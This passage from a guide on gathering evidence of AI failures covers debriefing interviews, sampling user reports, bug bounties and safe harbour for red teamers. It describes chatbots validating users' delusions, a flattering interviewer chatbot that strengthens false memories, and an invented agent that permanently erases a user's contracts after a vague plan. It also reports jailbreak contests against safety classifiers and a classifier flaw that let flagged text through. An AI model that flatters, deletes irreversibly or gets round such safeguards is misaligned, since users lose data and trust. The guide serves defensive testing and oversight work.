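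Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, had logs of 391,562 messages from 19 users who reported psychological harm. They write that interviews with many of these users corroborate the logs, but they don't measure how closely the two agree. They also left out logs that did not appear to show delusions. This built some agreement into the sample, because it would have excluded any user whose log didn't support her account of a delusion.

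The two studies suggest that accounts leave out much of what the chatbot did. Among the accounts that clearly described delusions, 49% mentioned the chatbot validating the person's beliefs. In the logs, more than 80% of the chatbots' messages contained markers of sycophancy. The studies covered different people and measured different things, so the percentages are not directly comparable. Still, if a complaint doesn't mention the chatbot's behavior, a developer shouldn't take that as evidence that the chatbot behaved well. Morrin and colleagues give a similar warning about outcomes that their accounts don't mention.

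Researchers can compare a user's memory of a failure with the chat record, because users can download their own histories. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people used their right under European data protection law to obtain their ChatGPT records, donated them and then answered a survey. The files can include the time of each message and the model that answered, which few users would remember. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan exported their complete histories, and a script on their own machines removed names and email addresses before the upload. A researcher could ask people to describe a failure from memory before requesting the export.

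### What a transcript cannot restore

Even a complete transcript of the rice conversation would not show whether the customer believed the answer. She may have trusted it completely, or she may have had doubts and eaten the salad anyway because she was in a hurry. She may have checked another website first. The right fix depends on what happened. A clearer warning might have helped if she already had doubts, but if she trusted the assistant completely, she needed a correct answer.

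Her later actions are sometimes recorded elsewhere, such as in a message to a friend or a note at the doctor's surgery, but her belief usually isn't, and hindsight can alter her memory of it. After being ill, she may remember being suspicious all along, or her anger at the assistant may make her remember trusting it more than she did. Rereading the transcript may help her remember other things, but it cannot correct either version. The best evidence of what she believed is something she wrote before she fell ill.

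### When to ask

A developer can ask for an account at the moment of failure, in a diary at the end of the day, through prompts at random times, or in an interview weeks later. The table compares these four methods. Its entries are inferences from the research on memory and from the usual drawbacks of interrupting people, since none of the experiments above tried all four methods on AI failures.

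| Method | What it preserves | What it costs | How it may alter use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report at the moment of failure | The wording, and what the user expected before she knew the outcome | An interruption, which most users will refuse; later harm is missing | She may lose her thread or abandon the task |
| End-of-day diary | The day's small failures and their first effects | Daily effort, and some of the detail | She may start checking answers so as to have something to write |
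| Prompts at random times | A sample of ordinary use, including what went well | Many interruptions for each failure found | She may become more watchful, or annoyed enough to use the product less |
| Interview weeks later | Consequences, and what she did about them | An interviewer's time; wording and earlier beliefs are least reliable | It cannot affect the use it asks about, but may make her warier afterwards |

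Some evidence from media research favours asking early. In *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity* (2025), an app tracked the phones of 495 adolescents and logged an average of 1.64 hours of social media use. The adolescents' reports made just after the tracking period averaged 1.63 hours, while their reports covering the past year averaged 1.44 hours. This support is modest because the two questions covered different periods and matching averages can hide large individual errors.

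Survey prompts suit common problems better than rare ones. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes an optional in-product pop-up with 11 multiple-choice questions about how people saw ChatGPT. The researchers linked the answers to usage data because answers may reflect how people see themselves more than what they do.

Suppose the supermarket's customers hold 10,000 conversations and notice a failure in 250 of them. If a prompt follows one conversation in 20, chosen at random, and everyone answers, the supermarket interrupts 500 conversations and learns of roughly 12 failures. A report button that customers press for 5% of the failures they notice would collect about the same number without interrupting anyone else. But only the prompts would let the supermarket estimate that customers notice a failure in between 1% and 4% of conversations.

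For a developer that already keeps logs, it matters less if a user forgets the exact wording than if she forgets what she expected. Her memory of what she expected is at risk as soon as she learns the outcome, which may be ten minutes or a month after the conversation. The supermarket could therefore ask her at the time for one sentence about what she expected or plans to do, and ask about the consequences later, once any have had time to appear. A red team can do the first part more easily than a customer can, because the organiser is paying for its time.

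## Running a debriefing interview

A debriefing is a structured conversation after a test session or an incident, in which an interviewer tries to learn what happened and why. The interviewer can recover details that logs leave out, such as what a user expected and why they pressed a button. Careless questioning can also create false memories, so the order and wording of the questions matter.

Researchers developed the main interview methods for crime witnesses and for people in demanding jobs, such as fire commanders. They don't seem to have tested these methods on AI red teamers or on users who had experienced an AI failure, so the procedure below is an adaptation.

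In an invented case, a freelance translator whose laptop is nearly full tells an AI agent, "Clear the old stuff out of my Work folder." The agent answers with a plan to delete duplicates and any files he hasn't opened for a year. Four seconds later he presses Approve. The agent permanently deletes 214 files, including the only copies of 31 signed contracts. That evening he can't find one of the contracts and writes to the developer, "Your agent deleted my files without asking." The developer arranges an interview for the next day.

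### The order of the interview

1. Secure the record. Before anyone talks to the translator, the developer saves the conversation, the agent's log of commands, its version and the list of deleted files. Logs can expire. If the developer leaves this until after the interview, it may have no way to check what he remembers.

2. Interview people separately. The translator was alone, but a red team has several witnesses, who can pick up details from each other. The organiser can bring them together later. Once they have compared notes, she can't get their independent accounts back.

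3. Ask for a free account. The interviewer says something like "Tell me everything, from just before you opened the agent until you found the contract missing", and doesn't interrupt. This gives her the translator's own version, including what he expected. If he sees the transcript first, he will probably just retell it. If she starts with specific questions, their wording can find its way into his account.

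4. Go through the record together. This is cued recall, remembering with the help of a record. Rereading his own message may remind the translator that he was late for a call when he sent it. He and the interviewer build a timeline of what was on the screen and what he was thinking at each point. They leave the first account unedited, because a difference between it and the log can be a finding. The translator says the agent never asked, while the log contains a plan and his approval. He may well be sincere. If someone can approve the deletion of 214 files and not remember it a day later, the approval screen needs work.

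5. Ask about decisions and near misses. The interviewer picks two or three moments at which the translator could have done something else. If she asks before they have settled the order of events, he may explain his approval by something he only learned that evening. She also asks whether anything similar has nearly happened before. He recalls that two weeks earlier the agent started on a folder he shares with a client, and that he stopped it because he happened to be watching. It hadn't occurred to him to report that.

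6. Ask about causes. The translator suspects a recent update. The interviewer writes this down as a guess, since he can't see how the agent works. If she had opened with this question, he might have fitted the rest of his account to the update.

7. Agree on the written report. The interviewer drafts it before the translator leaves, and he corrects it. They mark each statement as logged, remembered or guessed. If she writes it up a week later, her own memory becomes another source of error.

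It is less clear when the interviewer should read the transcript. If she reads it beforehand, she will know which moments to ask about, but she may steer the free account towards what she has read. If the transcript is brief, she can avoid that risk by reading it during a short break after the free account. If it is a long agent log, a colleague can read it in advance and mark the places worth asking about.

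### Three interview methods

The oldest of the three methods is the critical incident technique. In *The critical incident technique*, Flanagan (1954) described how to collect examples of people doing a job outstandingly well or badly. He preferred extremes because, he argued, people can identify them more accurately than behaviour nearer the average (quoted in University of Warwick, *Critical Incidents*, 2013). Researchers later used the technique to design job procedures and develop ethical standards for psychologists.

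An interviewer studying the file agent this way might ask 20 users about the last time it saved or wasted an hour of their time. She would ask what led up to it, what exactly they and the agent did, and why it turned out so well or so badly. This is a good way to find out which failures matter to users, but it doesn't work well for small errors, which people may not notice, and it can't measure how often anything happens.

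The critical decision method extends Flanagan's technique to the thinking behind an action. According to *Critical Decision Method*, a page on the psychologist Gary Klein's website, he and two colleagues developed it while studying fire commanders for the US Army Research Institute. In the interviews described in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988), the interviewer first asked the officer for the complete story, which seemed to make her a listener instead of an interrogator and to improve cooperation. She then worked out a timeline with him and asked about the points at which he could have acted differently. AHRQ's *Critical Incident Technique*, a guide from a US government health research agency, describes much the same steps under the older name. Its timeline includes what the person thought and perceived as well as physical events such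 as alarms.

Klein and MacGregor list several kinds of follow-up question. The table adapts eight of them to the deleted files.

| Subject | Question for the translator |
|---|---|
| Cues | What were you looking at when the plan came up? |
| Goals | What were you trying to get done, and did that change? |
| Expected effects | What did you think would happen once you pressed Approve? |
| Options | What else could you have done at that point? |
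| Earlier cases | Did it remind you of anything the agent had done before? |
| Errors | Is there anything you now think you misread? |
| Hypotheticals | What would you have done if the plan had named the contracts? |
| Missing information | What would you have wanted to know before you answered? |

The question about options needs care because, as Klein and MacGregor report, experts in the field rarely describe considering more than one. They recognise a situation as typical and do what usually works. The translator isn't an expert under pressure, but he may have approved ten similar plans that month without trouble. Asking him "Why did you approve it instead of checking the folder?" presupposes that he made a choice, and may lead him to invent a reason for it.

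Klein and MacGregor looked for incidents from the previous three months, although they found that memories of critical incidents seemed quite good even after a year or more. That finding only weakly supports delaying a debriefing. The incidents were vivid, sometimes with lives at stake, and an approval that took four seconds is much easier to forget. The people involved had also thought about and discussed the incidents since, which can change a memory as well as preserve it.

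The third method is the cognitive interview, which the psychologists Ronald Fisher and Edward Geiselman developed in the 1980s for police to use with witnesses. The interviewer asks the witness to picture the scene again, report every detail however trivial, tell the story in a different order, and describe it from another person's position. She might say to the translator, "Picture where you were sitting. What else was open on the screen?" Later she could ask him to start from the missing contract and work backwards. She should probably skip the change of position, because asking him to describe the events from the agent's position encourages him to make things up.

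Of the three, the cognitive interview has the best evidence on recall. Memon, Meissner and Fraser (2010), in *The Cognitive Interview*, reviewed 25 years of research and found that it produced a large increase in correct details and a small increase in errors. People invented details at a similar rate in cognitive and comparison interviews, and older adults benefited more than younger ones. These results replicated an earlier meta-analysis of 55 comparisons with nearly 2,500 interviewees. There, the cognitive interview raised the number of correct details by 0.87 standard deviations and the number of incorrect ones by 0.28. About 85% of the details were correct, compared with 82% in ordinary interviews.

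People report more in a cognitive interview than in an ordinary one, and about the same share of it is right. If an ordinary interview gave the developer 50 details, about nine would be wrong. If a cognitive interview gave it 70, ten or eleven would be wrong. Horry et al. (2020) describe a similar pattern in a version that witnesses complete by themselves. They suggest that people become more willing to report memories they are less sure of. A developer that sends users such a form could ask them to mark the details they are unsure of.

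For an AI failure, the interviewer can use the log to catch most errors about wording and order, so the extra mistakes there do little harm. But the developer most needs more detail about what the translator believed and what happened after he closed the laptop, and errors about those subjects can't be checked against the log.

### Leading and neutral questions

Suppose the interviewer has read the translator's complaint and believes it. Without meaning to, she may ask the questions on the left.

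| Leading question | Neutral question |
|---|---|
| When did you realise it had deleted your files without asking? | What happened after you sent your request? |
| Did it ignore your instruction to keep the contracts? | What did you ask it to do, as you remember it? |
| So there was no warning at all? | What did you see before the files went? |
| Was this after the update? | What, if anything, was different from other times you had used it? |

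The translator never told the agent to keep the contracts. But he may say yes because he is upset, he did want to keep them, and the interviewer seems to know the facts. The next table shows what each interview could contribute to the report.

| Part of the report | After leading questions | After neutral questions and a check of the log |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Clear old files but keep the contracts | "Clear the old stuff out of my Work folder"; no mention of contracts (logged) |
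| Approval | None, and no warning | Approved the plan after four seconds (logged); "something came up and I clicked it" (remembered) |
| Expectation | Not recorded | Deleted files would go to the bin, as they do when he deletes them himself (remembered) |
| Near miss | Not recorded | The agent began on a client's shared folder two weeks earlier and he stopped it (remembered; developer to check) |
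| Cause | The update | He suspects an update (guessed); same version for the past six weeks (logged) |
| Suggested repair | Make the agent ask before it deletes anything | Name the files in the plan, and move them to the bin instead of erasing them |

A developer that trusts the first version will spend time adding an approval step that already exists. If it checks that version against the log instead, it will find the approval and may dismiss the complaint as the user's mistake. In both cases, the agent keeps permanently deleting files after showing people a plan that doesn't name the files it will delete.

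The interviewer can share what she already knows. In healthcare, many debriefers use "advocacy-inquiry", which means stating what they observed and what they think of it, then asking how the other person saw it. *Helping healthcare teams to debrief effectively* analysed 50 video-recorded debriefings and found that this approach prompted more reflection. With the translator, the interviewer might say, "You approved the plan after four seconds, which seems quick for 214 files. How did it look to you?" Because the first half is her own statement, she should save it until they have been through the record and keep to facts in the log.

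She should also use the logs, rather than the interview, to estimate how often the agent does this sort of thing. Losing 31 contracts is a vivid event, and Klein and MacGregor warn that vivid or recent events can distort people's estimates of likelihood.

### Debriefing a red team together

Once its members have given separate accounts, a red team can also debrief as a group. Such sessions have been studied a good deal, though mostly for effects other than those on memory. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined 46 samples totaling 2,136 people or teams, mostly in simulated tasks. Debriefing improved performance by an average of 0.67 standard deviations, which the paper translates into about 25%. The average was 0.54 without three studies that had unusually large effects. Sessions lasted about 18 minutes on average.

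These studies measured how well people performed afterwards, for example in a simulator. They suggest that a red team that talks over its session may attack more skilfully in the next one, but they don't show that its members will remember more failures or describe them more accurately. Many also lacked random assignment, so some of the difference in performance may have other causes.

Debriefings with a facilitator had an average effect of 0.75, compared with 0.25 for those without one, but only two samples lacked a facilitator. Evidence is mixed on whether recordings improve debriefings, though a red team needs its transcripts anyway. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found almost the same effect with video or similar aids (0.66) as without them (0.62). A later meta-analysis of 61 studies, which found a larger overall effect of 0.79, concluded that objective recordings of performance consistently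 helped.

Team debriefings had a much larger effect on team performance (1.20) than on individual performance (0.41), although the first figure falls to 0.55 without the unusual studies. The organiser of a red team could therefore collect failures in the separate interviews and use the group session for questions that concern everyone, such as which areas nobody has tried and who should try them next. In the group session, a tester may also recognise someone else's failure as one she saw but thought too minor to mention, and the organiser should record that as a new statement.

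### Interviews run by an AI

An interview like the translator's might take half an hour, and the report another half hour. At that rate, 500 interviews and reports would take 500 hours of staff time, so most developers could follow up only the worst cases. An AI interviewer could talk to all 500 users at little extra cost, in their own languages and within minutes of the failure, while their memory of it is freshest. Some might also admit to a chatbot that they had clicked without reading.

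The main risk is suggestion, as with the agreeable chatbot in the robbery experiment by Chan and colleagues. In one example, a participant wrongly confirms the detail about the security camera. The chatbot says this is correct, adds that the camera probably filmed the robbers' vehicle, and praises the participant's attention to detail. After 10 to 20 minutes with this chatbot, people were about twice as confident in their false memories as people who had no interview, and they remained more confident a week later. People less familiar with chatbots were more susceptible, which is a concern for any developer with many new users.

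The experiment had no human interviewer, and the researchers had instructed the chatbot to agree, so it doesn't show that AI interviewers are worse than human ones. Chan and colleagues also cite a study in which a social robot that gave people false information affected their memories about as much as humans did. But a chatbot may become agreeable without being instructed to, as GPT-4o did after the April 2025 update. Many users will also be angry when the interview starts, and sympathising with an angry person can easily turn into agreeing with their version of events.

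The scripted chatbot in the experiment didn't comment on people's answers, but its misleading questions still produced false memories. A developer therefore has to control both what an AI interviewer asks and how it responds. The developer could give the AI a fixed opening question and a short list of neutral ones, and allow follow-up questions only about things the user has already mentioned. If the translator writes that the agent wiped his contracts, "What happened just before that?" is a safe reply, but "That must have been alarming, especially with no warning" introduces a detail he hasn't mentioned.

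The developer can check whether the rules work by sampling finished reports and counting the details that the interviewer mentioned before the interviewee did. It could learn more from a small experiment, asking volunteers to use an agent that fails in a known way, randomly assigning them to an AI interviewer, a human interviewer or a form, and comparing their accounts with the log. The human group would show whether the AI's errors are worse than those the developer already accepts from human interviewers.

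Until a developer has results of that kind, it would be sensible to use AI interviewers for the free account and a few fixed questions about routine failures. A person should conduct interviews about serious harm, partly because someone who has just been hurt by one AI system may not want to talk to another, and partly because the interviewer may have to stop the interview and find help.

### Testers exposed to disturbing material

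Some red teamers spend their days eliciting graphic or abusive material. Majumdar and colleagues warn that both the harmful content and the adversarial thinking can make testers less productive or harm them psychologically. Organisers can easily overlook the effects of adversarial thinking. A tester who writes all day in the voice of an abuser may be distressed by her own messages, even if the model refuses every one.

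"Debriefing" can also mean a counselling session after a distressing event. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli excluded studies of such sessions, so their results are not evidence that talking over a red-team exercise helps anyone recover from it. The two kinds of debriefing can conflict, because an interviewer seeking information wants the tester to picture the scene again and report every detail, which a distressed person may strongly want to avoid.

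The organiser should offer testers support separately from the debriefing, through someone who isn't collecting findings and won't tell the developer what testers say. She should tell testers beforehand what material to expect and let them decline it. If she expects severe material, she should also consult a clinician when planning the exercise.

The interviewer can also spare testers some distress. The transcript already contains the disturbing output, so the tester doesn't need to describe it. The interviewer can ask what the tester intended, what seemed to change the model's behaviour and what was surprising, and have a colleague review the worst passages without the tester. If the tester is upset, the interviewer should postpone the conversation and accept that the tester will forget some details. The tester's intentions will still be on record if she wrote them down in a sentence before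 each attempt.

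## Paying and protecting outside testers

Many people who could find flaws in an AI system don't work for its developer. The developer can pay them through a bug bounty or a contest, and can promise not to sue them or close their accounts. How it pays affects which failures they look for and how many reports they send. Its promises, and the secrecy agreements that often come with the money, affect what they dare to test and who else learns what they find.

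### What each way of paying rewards

A tester paid by the hour earns the same whether she finds ten flaws or none. She can therefore spend time on the long, friendly conversations in which the supermarket's assistant loses track of an allergy, but she can also work slowly or repeat attacks she already knows. The supermarket can tell which she did only from a full record of her session, including failed attempts.

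Paying a fixed sum for every valid finding encourages testers to send many reports. A tester who learns that the assistant invents a refund rule for saffron can ask about vanilla, cardamom and cloves, and submit four reports of one flaw. AI tools have also made it easier to write reports of flaws that don't exist. The open-source project curl ended its bounty in January 2026 after a surge of unreliable reports, including AI-generated ones, according to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*. The supermarket can discourage variants by paying once for each underlying cause, but it then has to work out which reports share a cause.

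If pay rises with severity, testers have a reason to look for serious flaws but also to exaggerate the flaws they find. Few will bother with small failures that annoy thousands of people, because those earn little. OpenAI's bounty for security flaws shows how elaborate such a scheme can become. OpenAI raised the maximum to about $172,000 in November 2026, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* breaks this down as $100,000 for an exceptional flaw, multiplied by 1.30 if the feature is recent, by 1.15 for a high-quality report, and by a loyalty bonus that works out at another 1.15.

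The quality bonus, worth $4,500 on a critical flaw with a base reward of $30,000, pays for the evidence a developer needs. Of the other two bonuses, one will probably lead testers to spend less time on older features, and the other pays a newcomer less than a veteran for the same discovery, although newcomers may look in places that veterans have stopped checking. Testers' rewards also depend on the developer's judgement of severity. Punto Informatico lists access to users' messages as an example of an exceptional flaw, yet one security firm had received only $5,000 for a flaw that exposed private chats.

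Paying only the first person to report a flaw rewards speed. Testers may send a report before they understand the flaw, and some flood a programme with weak reports to claim priority. HackerOne, which runs bounties for other organisations, treats this as misuse and permanently bans people for a third offence, according to pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026). Later finders have no financial reason to report the flaw, so the developer may not learn that several people found it independently.

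Contestants pursue whatever scores points. Someone with a technique that works on many targets may keep it until the last day so that rivals can't copy it and the organiser can't block it. Contests also miss failures that develop over months, such as a user's growing dependence on a companion app. Organisers can correct some of this with the right prizes. In 2025 Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a contest in attacking AI agents. It rewarded the number of successful attacks, but also the first success against a particular combination of model and behaviour, which gave people a reason not to wait. Another prize went to people who caught models refusing harmless requests, a failure that attackers would otherwise ignore.

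### One severe flaw or five easy ones

Suppose a tester has ten free hours. She can spend them making five easy findings that pay $100 each, or looking for a severe flaw that she has a 10% chance of finding. The easy findings would earn her $500, so the severe flaw would have to pay $5,000 for the expected earnings to be equal.

With a $5,000 prize, though, she earns nothing nine times out of ten. After ten attempts, or 100 hours of work, there is still a 35% chance she has found nothing. If she dislikes risk, she will want a prize of more than $5,000 to give up a guaranteed $500.

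How much more depends partly on her savings. A common way to model dislike of risk is to assume that doubling someone's money is worth the same to them whatever amount they start with. Under that assumption, a tester with savings of W dollars is indifferent between the two choices when

(1 + S/W)^0.1 = 1 + 500/W

The table gives the solutions for two testers, and the prize each would need if the developer also paid her $300 for the ten hours, whatever she found.

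| Tester | Prize needed, no fee | Prize needed with a $300 fee |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to risk | $5,000 | $2,000 |
| Dislikes risk, has $10,000 | $6,300 | $2,200 |
| Dislikes risk, has $2,000 | $16,600 | $3,000 |

The fee can save the developer money. An attempt by the tester with $2,000 costs the developer an average of $1,660 without the fee and $600 with it, because a developer that funds hundreds of attempts can absorb the failures more easily than she can. But as with hourly pay, she could collect the fee without trying, so the developer has to check that she tried.

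A programme that pays only for severe flaws will tend to attract people who can afford to earn nothing, and they may not resemble the people who use the product. Not paying for duplicate reports makes harder work more attractive by comparison. If a tester can find five easy flaws worth $100 each, but other people have already reported three of them, the tester earns only $200. A $2,000 prize for a severe flaw would match that on average if the tester had a one-in-ten chance of winning it.

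### What real programmes have paid for

Soon after OpenAI's security bounty opened, Fortune (2023) found that most rewards were between $200 and $300, although one was $6,500 and the advertised maximum was $20,000. By March 2025, the programme had rewarded 209 reports and OpenAI had raised the maximum to $100,000, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*.

Anthropic has run a private bounty and a public challenge on its "constitutional classifiers", separate AI models that screen users' messages to a chatbot and its replies. Testers had to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards on nearly every dangerous question in a field. For the bounty, Anthropic invited 405 people and set ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers*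 that the testers spent about 4,700 hours, with a likely range of 3,200 to 7,400. None found a universal jailbreak.

The public challenge, in February 2025, had eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that nobody answered all eight in the first five days and that four entrants did in the last two. One of the four had a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic considered another's borderline. Anthropic had offered $10,000 to the first entrant to finish and $20,000 to the first to finish with a universal jailbreak. It then decided to pay the other two as well.

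| Programme | People | Effort | Money | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's private bounty | 183 active | Over 3,000 hours | Up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak | No universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic's public challenge, 2025 | 339 | About 3,700 hours | $55,000 to four entrants | One universal jailbreak; three others answered every question |
| Gray Swan's agent contest, 2025 | Nearly 2,000 | 1.8 million attacks | $171,800 pool; 161 winners | Over 62,000 successful attacks |

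The Decoder gives the numbers of people and attacks for Gray Swan's contest, which ran for about a month.

Readers can't use the last column to rank the programmes, because each defined success differently. A Gray Swan success might be one agent breaking one rule, and many of the 62,000 successes may have used the same few techniques. Almost any model will also break after enough attempts. In a later Gray Swan contest, which the US standards agency NIST helped to analyse, over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts and broke all 13 models at least once.

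Only about 8% of Gray Swan's participants won a prize. Anthropic paid $55,000, or about $15 for each hour that people spent on its challenge, but 335 of the 339 participants earned nothing. Paying everyone that hourly rate would have cost the same, though it might not have attracted the same people.

The public challenge may have succeeded for reasons other than its prizes or openness. The bounty had tested an early version of the classifiers that refused too many harmless questions, and the challenge gave people instant scores from an automatic grader, which a real attacker wouldn't have. Anthropic announced the prizes on the third day, and the first complete success came on the sixth. That timing is weak evidence that the money mattered, because people had also had three more days to learn how the system behaved.

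The definition of success also determines which failures a developer hears about. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that the bounty's goal was a single universal jailbreak, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also have revealed worrying gaps. But Sharma and colleagues say that pay depended on testers' success rate and that testers extracted some harmful information. Under the strictest criteria, no tester got answers to more than six of the ten questions.

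One report in the bounty did look like a universal jailbreak. The cause was a mistake in how Anthropic had connected the classifiers, which let a short stretch of text through after a classifier had flagged it. The tester had found a real flaw, though not the kind the bounty was for. If the leak had been too small to look like a jailbreak, a tester interested only in the prize might have ignored it.

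The automatic grader also affected who could win, because it refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% on one question. Most people tried again. Because Anthropic had kept the submissions, it was able to regrade the work of two entrants who had fallen one question short.

Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues see public red-teaming events partly as a way to teach people how AI systems fail, but they object that the public gets to test only systems that companies have already built. Their paper, *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, draws on 26 interviews and their observation of three such events. In October 2026, Gray Swan announced in its *Latest News* a $300,000 challenge that it hopes will attract people of all backgrounds.

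### What a bounty leaves out

In March 2026 OpenAI opened a public bounty for safety problems that don't count as security flaws. OpenAI (2026) lists three categories: leaks of OpenAI's own secrets, ways around account restrictions, and agents that do harm, for example by following an attacker's hidden instructions to leak a user's data. Such an attack must work at least half the time to qualify. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* gives a top reward of $7,500.

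OpenAI's rules exclude jailbreaks, including those that only make a model rude or produce information anyone could find with a search engine. OpenAI may pay for other flaws if they lead directly to user harm and have a discrete fix. A report about the agent that deleted the translator's contracts would have a good chance of qualifying, because the harm was material and the developer could change the approval screen. A report of the April 2025 sycophancy would have been less likely to qualify, because a tester could hardly have offered a discrete fix for a model's tone.

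Developers have good reasons to keep a bounty narrow. People can produce an almost unlimited supply of rude or false answers, someone has to read every report, and payment can attract more reports than a team can check, as happened at curl. OpenAI's rules describe disallowed content as "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes", according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. OpenAI runs separate private bounties for the most dangerous jailbreaks. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to get all five of its biology questions answered with one prompt. OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent in July and doubled the reward.

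The forum post replies that developers should pay for almost any flaw that could cause substantial harm, and that AI models could help with the grading. It also criticises the 50% rule, because an attacker may need only one success. An attack that works one time in five will succeed at least once in five attempts 67% of the time. A developer would need to try such an attack 14 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it work, compared with five times for an attack that works half the time. The extra attempts are a real but small burden when the harm is severe and software can do the retrying, so the rule looks too strict for the worst flaws.

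When the post appeared, OpenAI had rewarded six findings through its safety bounty, and the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. The author thinks this is most likely because OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust, but adds that too few people may know about the bounty or that OpenAI may be rejecting reports to save money. The bounty's narrow scope could also explain the low numbers. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it rejects or why.

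### Legal risks and safe harbour

Testing an AI system often means breaking its terms of service, which tend to forbid the outputs that red teams try to elicit. The developer can then close the tester's account, which she may need for the rest of her work. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) report in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts used for public interest research. One co-author, the artist Reid Southen, had helped to document what he and a colleague called Midjourney's "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning.

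In the United States, the developer could also sue. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows civil claims for accessing a computer without authorisation, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows civil claims for bypassing technical protections on copyrighted work. It isn't clear how either law applies to someone who uses prompts to get around a model's safeguards. But when the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

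Longpre and colleagues say that these risks lead researchers to choose safer topics, such as text instead of images, and to share findings only with close contacts. Their evidence comes from informal discussions with colleagues. They acknowledge that these discussions leave out anyone the risks had deterred entirely, so nobody knows how much testing developers lose this way.

A safe harbour is a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith and within stated rules. Longpre and colleagues proposed one promise about legal action and another about accounts. In the first, the developer treats the research as authorised, waives the terms of service that would forbid it, and makes no copyright claim over safeguards that testers get around. In the second, the developer tries not to penalise testers and offers an appeal if it suspends one. In return, testers report flaws promptly, avoid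 harming users, and stop if they come across other people's data. They also keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

In 2024 the safe harbours that developers offered mostly covered conventional security research, and Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide alone whether someone had acted in good faith. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model safety after seeing a draft of the proposal. According to a copy of its bounty rules from that year, OpenAI protected research on problems with the model's behaviour but did not pay for reports of them. Testers should therefore check separately what a programme pays for and what it protects.

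In January 2026, HackerOne introduced standard terms for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). A company that adopts them agrees not to take legal action over good-faith research, to grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and to support testers if someone else makes a claim against them. In its guidance, HackerOne says that a company shouldn't decide alone what counts as good faith and can't withdraw protection retroactively. Companies have to opt in to the AI terms, whereas HackerOne's older terms for security research apply by default to new programmes. Adopting the AI terms doesn't widen a bounty's scope.

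A developer can make promises only for itself, so some risks remain.

| Risk | What a safe harbour can do |
|---|---|
| The developer sues | Rule it out, if the tester keeps to the rules |
| The developer closes her account | Prevent or reverse it, if the promise mentions accounts |
| Another company sues | Confirm that the developer authorised the research |
| A prosecutor brings charges | Not bind the prosecutor |
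| Her tests affect a supplier's model | Protect her only from claims by the company that made the promise |

The last risk matters for the supermarket because it buys its model from another company. It can promise not to sue over tests of its own app, but HackerOne's terms apply only to systems that the organization adopting them owns or controls. So the supermarket should get the supplier's agreement before inviting anyone to attack the assistant.

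Protecting testers from criminal law is harder. In some places, asking a model for certain images is illegal whatever the purpose, and no company can authorise it. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security researchers. HackerOne's chief legal officer told CyberScoop (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*) that this policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research, such as studying a model's harmful answers without breaking into a system.

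### Secrecy agreements

Some of the highest-paying jailbreak bounties are private. Applicants to OpenAI's and Anthropic's biology programmes need the company's approval and must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), which pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, participants may reveal that the programme exists and that they belong to it. They need permission to disclose almost anything else, including the test questions, details of the classifiers, and jailbreaks that Anthropic has already fixed. Anthropic may use and publish their submissions indefinitely.

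The case for secrecy is strong while a jailbreak still works. Publishing it could help someone get dangerous biological information, and publishing a classifier's details could help people evade it. If the test questions became public, a developer could no longer tell whether a new technique was general or tailored to those questions. Secrecy also makes it easier for Anthropic to give participants free access to a test model and to try out unreleased classifiers.

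Anthropic asks much less of researchers who report ordinary security flaws. In its disclosure policy, which CyberScoop quotes, Anthropic supports their right to publish and asks them to coordinate the timing so that nobody is harmed.

Researchers reply that secrecy leaves other people exposed. The same jailbreak can work on several companies' models, and in *FLARE-AI* Longpre and colleagues found that companies don't by default pass on the reports they receive, so the finder has to warn each one herself. Read literally, Anthropic's agreement forbids participants to do that without the company's consent. In a 2024 paper, Longpre and colleagues add that excessive caution makes research harder to reproduce and delays public awareness of the most sensitive flaws. They also object to companies choosing their own testers, because applicants with connections seem to do better and others may never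 get a reply.

Once a developer has fixed a flaw, there is less reason to keep it secret, though the same technique may still work on other developers' systems. A fairer agreement would let testers warn other affected developers immediately, and publish after 90 days unless the developer could show that publication would still be dangerous. The developer could also publish how many reports it received, accepted and paid for, which would give attackers almost no help.

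Without such terms, a tester who wants to publish can refuse to sign and test the public product instead. She then gives up the reward and free access. Before she starts, she also needs to check that the developer's safe harbour covers jailbreaks.

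## Collecting reports from users inside a product

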